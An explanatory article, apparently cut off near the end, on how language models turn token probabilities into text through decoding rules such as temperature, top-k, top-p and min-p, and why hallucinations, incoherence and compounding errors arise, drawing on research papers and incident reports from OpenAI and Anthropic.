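# Why sampled text from language models goes wrong, and which remedies fix which failures

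## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To write a reply, the software around the model uses those probabilities to pick a piece (usually at random, with likelier pieces picked more often), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software picks a special marker that means "end of text".

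The replies are mostly good, but some are false or gibberish, and a few are abusive. The loop can produce a bad reply because the probabilities are bad, or because the random pick is unlucky even though the probabilities are fine. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other.

### From scores to probabilities

The piece of text in question is a token, meaning a word or a part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand by the estimate of Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For every token *v* in the vocabulary the network outputs one number, the logit $z_v$. A logit can be any number at all, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes it one:

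$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

Take the text "The capital of Australia is", and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens: Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and something absurd, say "marmalade". Suppose the logits are 4.94, 3.91, 2.20 and 0. Their exponentials are about 140, 50, 9 and 1, which sum to 200. So Canberra gets 140/200 = 0.70, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.045 and marmalade 0.005. (These numbers are invented, and a current model would put far more on Canberra. They are convenient because they contain a right answer, two plausible wrong ones and a piece of nonsense.)

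A reply is many tokens long, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it in the usual way:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, including the ones the software has just picked. If the software picks "Sydney", the next probabilities are for text that follows "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the most likely continuations may well be about the harbour. A picked token stays in the text, though the model can write a correction later.

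### From probabilities to a token

Decoding is the rule that uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token. Aboulalaâ splits it into two steps that most accounts treat as one. The rule may first reshape the probabilities, and then it draws a token from them.

To draw a token, the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the four tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Canberra covers 0 to 0.70, Sydney 0.70 to 0.95, Melbourne 0.95 to 0.995, and marmalade the rest. The sampler then picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and outputs the token whose piece contains it. A value of 0.31 gives Canberra and 0.83 gives Sydney. What the model has learnt about language and Australia affects the draw only through the lengths of the pieces. Someone who asks the question in ten separate conversations has only about a 3% chance of reading Canberra every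 time (0.70 to the tenth power).

What engineers adjust is the reshaping.

**Greedy decoding** does away with the dart and takes the longest piece:

$$x_t = \arg\max_v P(v)$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which here is "Canberra". This is often the right choice for a question with a one-word answer, but it maximises the probability of each step, not of the whole text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another opening has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and produces a text of probability 0.18, though one of probability 0.36 was available. It also tends to produce flat text that falls into loops. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists both defects and notes that the method is still widely used.

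**Temperature** keeps the dart and changes the lengths of the pieces. The software divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 2, the four weights 140, 50, 9 and 1 become their square roots, 11.8, 7.1, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.52, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.04. The nonsense token, marmalade, is now almost nine times as likely as at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, the weights are squared, and the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.11, 0.004 and, for marmalade, roughly one in 22,000. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tokens become equally likely as *T* rises and how the rule turns into greedy decoding as *T* approaches zero. Dividing by zero is impossible, so "temperature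 zero" is a conventional name for greedy decoding.

Temperature never takes a token off the line. However cold the setting, marmalade keeps some sliver. Hence truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero and stretches the rest to fill the gap. If *A* is the set of tokens that survive, then

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad P'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

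The three common kinds of truncation differ only in how they choose *A*.

**Top-k** keeps the *k* most probable tokens:

$$A_k = \text{the } k \text{ tokens with the largest } P(v)$$

Setting *k* = 3 removes "marmalade" from the candidates, and setting *k* = 1 gives greedy decoding. The weakness of top-*k* sampling is that *k* stays fixed while the shape of the probability distribution changes from one step to the next. Aboulalaâ gives the example of "The capital of France is", where one token has nearly all the probability and a *k* of 50 would keep 49 bad ones. After "The story begins with", the same *k* might exclude hundreds of good continuations.

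**Top-p**, also known as nucleus sampling, was the answer of Holtzman and colleagues to that problem. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*:

$$A_p = \text{the smallest set } A \text{ such that } \sum_{v \in A} P(v) \ge p$$

The set is small when one token has most of the probability and large when many tokens have similar probabilities. With *p* = 0.9 in the Australian example, the set contains Canberra and Sydney, because Canberra alone has a probability of 0.70 and the two together reach 0.95. After rescaling, Canberra has a probability of 0.74 and Sydney 0.26.

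**Min-p** compares each token with the leader. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keep every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the largest one:

$$A_{\text{min}} = \{\, v : P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_u P(u) \,\}$$

They suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a feel for the rule at 0.1: when the leading token has probability 0.8 the floor is 0.08, and when the leader has only 0.05 the floor drops to 0.005, which lets in many more candidates. For Canberra at 0.70, a fraction of 0.1 puts the floor at 0.07 and leaves the same two cities as top-p. A fraction of 0.05 puts it at 0.035, and Melbourne squeezes back in. (Whether min-p gives better text than the older rules is in dispute: Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the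 evidence for it and found no advantage.)

Side by side, the rules do this to the example:

| Decoding rule | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Absurd token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reshaping (temperature 1) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |
| Top-k, *k* = 3 | 0.704 | 0.251 | 0.045 | 0 |
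| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

As the Sydney column shows, truncation removes the absurd answer but keeps the false one. It even raises Sydney's probability slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, because the remaining tokens share the probability of the deleted ones. A stricter threshold, such as a *p* of 0.70, would delete Sydney too, but the same threshold would then apply to the opening of a story, where a token of middling probability is usually a good one. The probabilities rank Sydney second but don't indicate that it is false.

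Greedy decoding gets this example right only because the model already ranks Canberra first. None of these rules changes the ranking. If Sydney had a probability of 0.50 and Canberra 0.45, greedy decoding would name Sydney every time, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise Sydney's probability to 0.55. The textbook *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about temperature, which changes how tokens are sampled from the model's distribution but not the model's knowledge.

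Most systems combine these rules, and the order in which they apply them changes the result. According to Aboulalaâ, the usual order is temperature, then top-k, then top-p. If a temperature of 2 is applied before top-p at 0.9, it flattens the probabilities enough that top-p keeps Melbourne, giving Canberra 0.54, Sydney 0.32 and Melbourne 0.14. If top-p is applied first, it removes Melbourne, and the temperature then gives Canberra 0.63 and Sydney 0.37. Two programs with identical settings can therefore behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues report, for example, that the inventors of min-p applied temperature after truncation in their first study with human raters and before it in their second.

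### Three kinds of bad output

People call almost any bad output from a language model a hallucination. It helps to keep three failures apart.

A **hallucination** is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the documents the model was given. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is an example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all believable but wrong. Researchers call errors like these extrinsic because they contradict the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt itself. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one.

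*Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers (Türkoğlu, 2026), counts information as hallucination if it is false or unsupported by the evidence supplied. So if a model's summary of an article adds a fact that isn't in the article, that addition is a hallucination even if it is true.

**Incoherence** is text that fails as language or as an answer, such as gibberish, stray fragments of another language, or endless repetition. "The capital of Australia is marmalade" is incoherent because no reader would believe it. Both too little and too much randomness can cause incoherence, though of different kinds. In a well-known 2019 example, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for a highly probable text, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from the unmodified probabilities,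 which allowed more randomness, it wrote about cattle that spoke a "Bolivian linguistic thing".

**Out-of-character output** is toxic, hostile or bizarre text that an assistant was trained not to produce. The text may be fluent and even accurate. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the model's training. A model trained only to predict text is working correctly when it continues a hostile forum thread with more hostility, but the same text from a customer-service assistant is a failure.

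All three terms describe the text itself, however the model produced it. "Sydney" is a hallucination whether it came from an unlucky random draw or was the model's top-ranked answer. A single reply can also show more than one failure. For example, a reply that names Sydney, insults the user, and then repeats the insult over and over shows all three.

### From base model to assistant

The probabilities themselves come from training, which happens in stages.

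The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The network reads an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is

$$-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. If the text reads "Canberra" and the network gave that 0.70, the penalty is 0.36. Had the text read "marmalade", it would have been 5.3. The procedure nudges the weights to lower the average penalty, over and over. Nothing in the formula refers to Australia, only to what people wrote about it, and so, as Aboulalaâ remarks, a high probability means that a text is typical and not that it is correct.

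A base model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training, gives the standard example. A base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question tends to follow another in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows real output from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, responded to the same prompt with two sentences about Bush's presidency.

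Those later stages are together called post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same penalty as pretraining but trains the network on requests paired with good replies. The network learns to produce similar replies, which makes it answer a question instead of continuing its text.

The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. A fine-tuning demonstration shows only one good answer, while a preference pair also includes an answer for the model to move away from. The comparison also applies to whole answers rather than to the next token.

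Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. Verma distinguishes the post-training stages by who or what judges the model's output. In fine-tuning, nothing judges it, and the model learns by imitating examples. In preference training, the judge is a person or a model trained to predict what people prefer. In the last stage, the judge is a program, whose result can't be changed by flattery, although it may be checking the wrong thing.

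The developers of one family of models have published its whole training sequence, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and then on another 50 to 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Fine-tuning, preference training and training with verifiable rewards come after that. For the larger of the two model sizes, the base model took about 47 days to train and post-training took about nine. These times roughly indicate how much of a model's factual content was in place before anyone started to turn it into an assistant.

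### Where the remedies act

We can change a language model's output in three ways. Decoding settings change how the next token $x_t$ is chosen from the probabilities $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, but not the probabilities themselves. A different prompt changes the preceding text $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, and therefore the probabilities, while the weights $\theta$ stay the same. Further training changes the weights.

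In chain-of-thought prompting, worked examples or an instruction in the prompt lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, so the answer's probabilities depend on those steps.

The other remedies are all forms of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to generate answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on existing preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the answers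 instead of people, often using a written list of principles.

In RLHF, people judge the answers, while in RLAIF a model does. DPO is a way of updating the model being trained, and it works on preference pairs from either source. Who judges and how to update are therefore separate decisions, and either kind of judge can be combined with either DPO or reinforcement learning. The question "is DPO better than RLAIF?" is confused because it compares an update method with a source of judgments.

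Olmo 3's preference stage, for example, uses DPO, but people did not label the pairs one by one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes that training data and reports that, in one portion, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from the output of 23 open models. Another portion, of 125,000 pairs, had no judge. Its makers paired an answer from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

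## How one unlikely token can derail an answer

At every step, the sampler has a small chance of picking a token that no sensible writer would use there. A long reply takes hundreds of picks, so these small chances add up. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a single bad pick can affect the rest of the reply.

### The unreliable tail

The classic evidence comes from Holtzman and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. They had it continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each, using various decoding rules. When they sampled from the unmodified probabilities, a story about whales stranded on the Australian coast turned into one about a migration of "white-bat and umidauda", the second of which does not exist.

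They blamed what they called the unreliable tail. At any step, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be wrong, and the model gives each of them a tiny probability. Each error is negligible, but there are a great many of them. If 50,000 bad tokens get one chance in five million apiece, together they get 1%. (The "marmalade" of the Canberra example stands in for this whole crowd.)

Suppose the tail holds a share *t* of the probability at every step. The chance of writing *n* tokens without once drawing from it is

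$$P(\text{no tail token}) = (1-t)^n$$

If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no tail token is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and the average answer of that length would contain five. With a tail of 0.1%, the chance of containing none is about 61%. Both tail sizes are realistic. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it typically sets top-p to 0.99 or 0.999, which removes up to 1% or 0.1% of the probability at each step.

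An unlikely token also harms the text that follows it. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted its own unmodified samples less well than human text, with a perplexity of 22.7 for the samples and 12.4 for the human text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Their explanation is that each odd token makes the preceding text less like anything in the training data, so the model's next probabilities are worse and the text is less likely to recover.

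Holtzman and colleagues found that avoiding randomness altogether caused the opposite failure, repetition. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 74% of passages, compared with 0.3% for human text. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once and outputs the best, did so in 29% with 16 candidates. The loops form because each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. The researchers found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases sampled at random. Once greedy decoding enters such a loop, the next copy is always the most probable choice, so it stays there unless a random draw breaks the repetition.

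Human text has a much lower probability per token than the loops beam search produces, so a more thorough search for probable text would not lead to better writing. With 64 or more candidates, on the story about unicorns, beam search produced no text at all. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly uses less probable words. A decoder therefore has to allow some moderately unlikely tokens but exclude very unlikely ones.

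### Why cutting the tail works

Top-p was a rule of thumb when it appeared. Four years later Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved why a rule of this kind can work. Let $p^*(v)$ be the true probability of a token, meaning how often people would write it at that point, and $\hat p(v)$ the model's probability. Suppose the model never underestimates any token by more than a factor of $e^{-\delta}$:

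$$\hat p(v) \ge e^{-\delta}\, p^*(v) \quad \text{for every } v$$

Probabilities add up to one, so a token can only have what the others leave over:

$$\hat p(v) = 1 - \sum_{u \neq v} \hat p(u) \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\delta}\,(1 - p^*(v))$$

For a token that people would never write there, $p^*(v)$ is zero and the right-hand side is $1 - e^{-\delta}$. The model can't give impossible tokens much probability without taking too much from the possible ones. So a decoder that keeps only tokens with probability above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ always drops every impossible one.

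How reassuring this is depends on $\delta$. If the model always gives possible tokens at least 95% of their true probability, the safe threshold is 0.05. If it gives even one of them only half its true probability, the safe threshold rises to 0.5, which would make most writing impossible. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 never sets its threshold above 0.1. The proof therefore explains why a threshold is the right kind of fix, but it doesn't guarantee that the settings people use are safe.

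The threshold also deletes rare tokens that a person might well have written. And when the model ranks an absurd token above a good one, no threshold can remove the absurd token and keep the good one. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these misrankings to the "softmax bottleneck". The network computes its logits from an internal list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, so it cannot produce some patterns of probability. They built an experimental rule that uses this structure to decide which tokens to allow. In pilot tests, it beat the threshold rules when the settings were close to greedy.

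In this theorem, a token is impossible if nobody would write it, so the theorem gives no reason to remove a falsehood that some people do write, such as "Sydney".

### Must a long answer go wrong?

The tail arithmetic looks a lot like a popular argument that language models can never be reliable at length. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of being wrong. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

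$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time. Yann LeCun made the argument famous in 2023, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives it a formal statement. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

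Nobody disputes the algebra. As Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts the matter, the question is whether real systems meet its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

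The conclusion changes if the error rate isn't constant. Let $e_t$ be the error rate at step *t*, given that everything so far is right. The probability that the whole text is right is then the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$, which goes to zero only if the sum of the error rates grows without limit. If the rates shrink fast enough as the text accumulates, perhaps because the first page has settled most of what the second can contain, the probability levels off above zero.

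The assumption that a model can't recover from an error is even weaker. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer, revise it, and finish with the right one. In that case the probability of error rises and then falls, which the formula doesn't allow.

The tail arithmetic also differs from LeCun's argument here. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, the chance of avoiding every unlikely token is 0.7%, however the draws influence one another. But an unlikely token may be nothing worse than a clumsy synonym.

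Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply on that difference. They split an answer's *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby words mostly settle:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

According to one measurement, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. At that rate, a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens. If the error rate is 1% on those and zero on the others, the answer comes out right 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens had a 1% error rate.

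That is a large improvement, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if key tokens stay at 9% of the text. A 5,000-token answer would then have 450 of them and come out right about 1% of the time. The argument works only if *k* grows more slowly than the length or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this because they think even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. They also say that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their gentler curves are not fitted to data.

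In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) narrow the key tokens down further, to the hard decisions among them. They re-examined the studies cited for steep decay and concluded that accuracy in those studies falls mainly with factors such as the size of the problem or the number of facts to combine, rather than with the number of tokens. They also argue that the same types of failure recur. In one coding test, two types of error covered 86% of failures across 14 models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the two, a failed assertion, only means that the program ran and gave a wrong result. They accept that reliability remains hard to achieve wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task.

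Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, keeps the exponential and states what it takes to get it. Suppose that at each of *L* steps there is a chance of at least $\epsilon$ that the next token, by itself, puts the answer beyond an acceptable distance from a correct one. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) \le e^{-\epsilon L}$$

and earlier errors can speed the decline. One of the theorem's conditions is that later text never brings an answer back towards the correct one, which is LeCun's second assumption in a more careful form. Majumdar also argues that the decline is gentler for code, where a token depends mostly on its neighbours, than for poetry, where a bad line can spoil a rhyme scheme or a mood throughout. Both of the bounds behind this contrast are exponentials, however, so it rests on constants that the theorem leaves open. A checker that finds and repairs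 errors as the text grows would slow the decline. Such checkers exist for brackets and data types but hardly for poems.

Both camps agree that long answers fail if errors are permanent and arrive at a steady rate. Whether errors are permanent is an empirical question about particular models, which researchers can investigate by changing a token and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Tokens where an answer forks

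Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. The model first wrote an answer by greedy decoding. At every token of that answer they looked for alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, put each alternative in place of the original, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. A second model then extracted the final answers. This gave them, for every position in the text, a distribution over final answers. A fork is a position where that distribution suddenly changes. (The procedure used about a million tokens per question, which is why there were so few questions.)

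One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The next token was "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. After that token, the final answers were concentrated on Mia Sara, and the sampled answer also placed her in a film she was not in. When "Robin" was in the same position, the continuations had quite different endings.

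Other forks were harder to predict. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis at a certain point.

| Task | Answers with at least one detected fork | Average chance of avoiding a sharp change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
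| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The last column estimates how often a randomly sampled answer would contain no token that sharply shifts the distribution of final answers. With two possible answers, a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8 would count. The estimates are all low, even for the coin flips, where the statistical test found no forks.

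The original answer came from greedy decoding, so "Mia" was the most probable token at that point, not a tail token. A random draw could have picked "Robin" and avoided the error. The alternatives weren't in the tail either, since each had a probability of at least 5%, and top-p at 0.99 keeps every token that is at least that likely.

If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from only 30 continuations will typically be off by nine percentage points, and a curve made of such estimates will jump about by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the apparent instability came from this chance variation. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two open models with 8 billion weights each, one trained to reason at length. They drew 200 continuations for each alternative, and 1,000 for a couple of questions.

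With that many samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp changes, the forks, remained. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as pure sampling error should. So most of the jitter in small samples comes from the measurement, and most tokens do not put the answer at risk. (An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft, under human direction.) It is still unknown whether this holds for much larger models, or for questions without four answer options.

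The idea that a few tokens decide the outcome fits the two experiments, taken together, much better than a constant risk at every token does. The experiments don't show how the number of such tokens grows with length, which Arbuzov and colleagues need for their argument.

### Defending a wrong first word

In the actress example, the first falsehood led to a second, about the film. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tried to produce this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions are hard to answer in one step, but GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" before showing any working 96% of the time, and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) did so 98% of the time.

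The first word of the answer was often wrong, and the model then wrote an explanation to match. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (It is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.) Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing. They then asked the same model about the supporting claim in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The model could have avoided the second falsehood, but the first was already in the text, and a continuation that agrees with the text so far is usually more probable.

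A bias towards answering "No" could explain the results on prime numbers, but not those on senators and flights. Every number in the first set was prime, so "No" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to each question about a factor. In the senator and flight questions, the wrong answer was "Yes", while the correct answer to the check was still "No".

All of this happened under greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the first wrong word. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that adding randomness changed very little. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to 83% of questions at temperature zero and to 82% at 0.9. Beam search, which they could try only on the open model Llama 2 70B, did not change that model's average error rate. Telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to work step by step before answering helped a great deal on these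 questions.

Snowballing therefore shows how an early error affects the rest of an answer, whatever caused the error. A "No" sampled by bad luck would have the same effect as one the model had been confident in. Snowballing is also a reason not to assume that models will recover from early mistakes, although Zhang and colleagues did see GPT-4 retract one in a few cases.

These are old models, and the questions suited the purpose unusually well. But the same thing can happen when one model's output becomes another's input. In 2026 *The Hallucination Snowball* followed 346 planted errors through a chain of four AI agents that analyse company finances. A false figure from the first stage went into a calculation, then into prose, then into an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors at the first stage and 51% at the last, and 24% reached the final output without being detected at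 any stage.

### When the token-choosing machinery breaks

Readers can seldom tell from an ordinary bad answer whether the random draw of a token or the model's probabilities caused it. In two cases, though, companies traced bad text to faults in the software that runs the model; the model's weights had not changed.

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to write nonsense. One reply, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT started speaking gibberish*, included the words "the pool to the land to the top of the seam". VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) describes replies that mixed Spanish with English, invented words, or repeated phrases. OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), traces the fault to the step where the system chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. An update meant as an optimisation had caused the low-level programs that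 do the arithmetic to return wrong results on some configurations of graphics chips. OpenAI restored normal service about seven and a half hours after announcing that it was investigating.

The text from that day resembles GPT-2's unmodified samples more than a hallucination, such as a confident error about a senator. It is partly grammatical but meaningless.

Anthropic found that three separate bugs had affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected the choice of tokens. One of those two, a misconfiguration on some servers that began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A person who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2.

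The remaining bug affected top-k. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to make errors only among the least probable of them. Because of a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips), it sometimes dropped the *most* probable token instead. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the chips were handling together, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

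This bug doesn't always produce gibberish. If the software drops Canberra from the four-token example and rescales the rest, Sydney gets 0.83, Melbourne 0.15 and marmalade 0.017. The answer would usually be fluent but false, even though the model's probabilities were right. Thai characters in an English sentence are strong evidence of a decoding fault, but their absence doesn't rule one out.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. That recovery makes such bugs harder to detect, but it is also some of the better evidence that a bad token doesn't always ruin an answer.

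## Why models state falsehoods however their text is sampled

A sampler that works perfectly will still produce falsehoods if the model gives them enough probability. How much decoding settings can help depends on where the correct answer ranks in probability among the alternatives, as two hypothetical cases show.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and five wrong answers have 0.12 each. Greedy decoding always picks the right answer, while sampling from the unmodified probabilities picks a wrong one 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.69.

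Now suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.5, the right one has 0.3, and twenty other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer. Unmodified sampling gives the right answer 30% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5, which helped in the first case, cuts that to 26%.

For some questions, a model gives no answer a much higher probability than the rest. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If the training data contains nothing about a person's birthday, a model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and any rule for choosing among them will be wrong for about 364 people out of 365.

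### Writing truths is harder than recognising them

Kalai and his co-authors asked why a base model gives any probability to falsehoods. They assume that every training text is true and prove that a well-trained base model will still make certain errors. The theory first appeared in the September 2025 preprint, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

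The proof links writing to an easier task, which is sorting finished texts into valid and invalid. Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. If the base model gives a text *x* the probability $\hat p(x)$, its error rate under unmodified sampling is the total probability of the errors:

$$\text{err} = \hat p(E)$$

The sorting task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can serve as the sorter. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of items this sorter gets wrong, then

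$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration. Roughly, a base model writes errors at least twice as often as it fails to recognise valid and invalid texts.

The factor of two comes from the sorter's two kinds of mistake. It accepts an error when the model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. The same text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. The sorter rejects a valid text when the model gives it too little probability. If such texts make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test, and a calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. When errors far outnumber valid texts, this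 bound is close to zero, so almost all of the 30% must go to errors, which is nearly twice the 15%.

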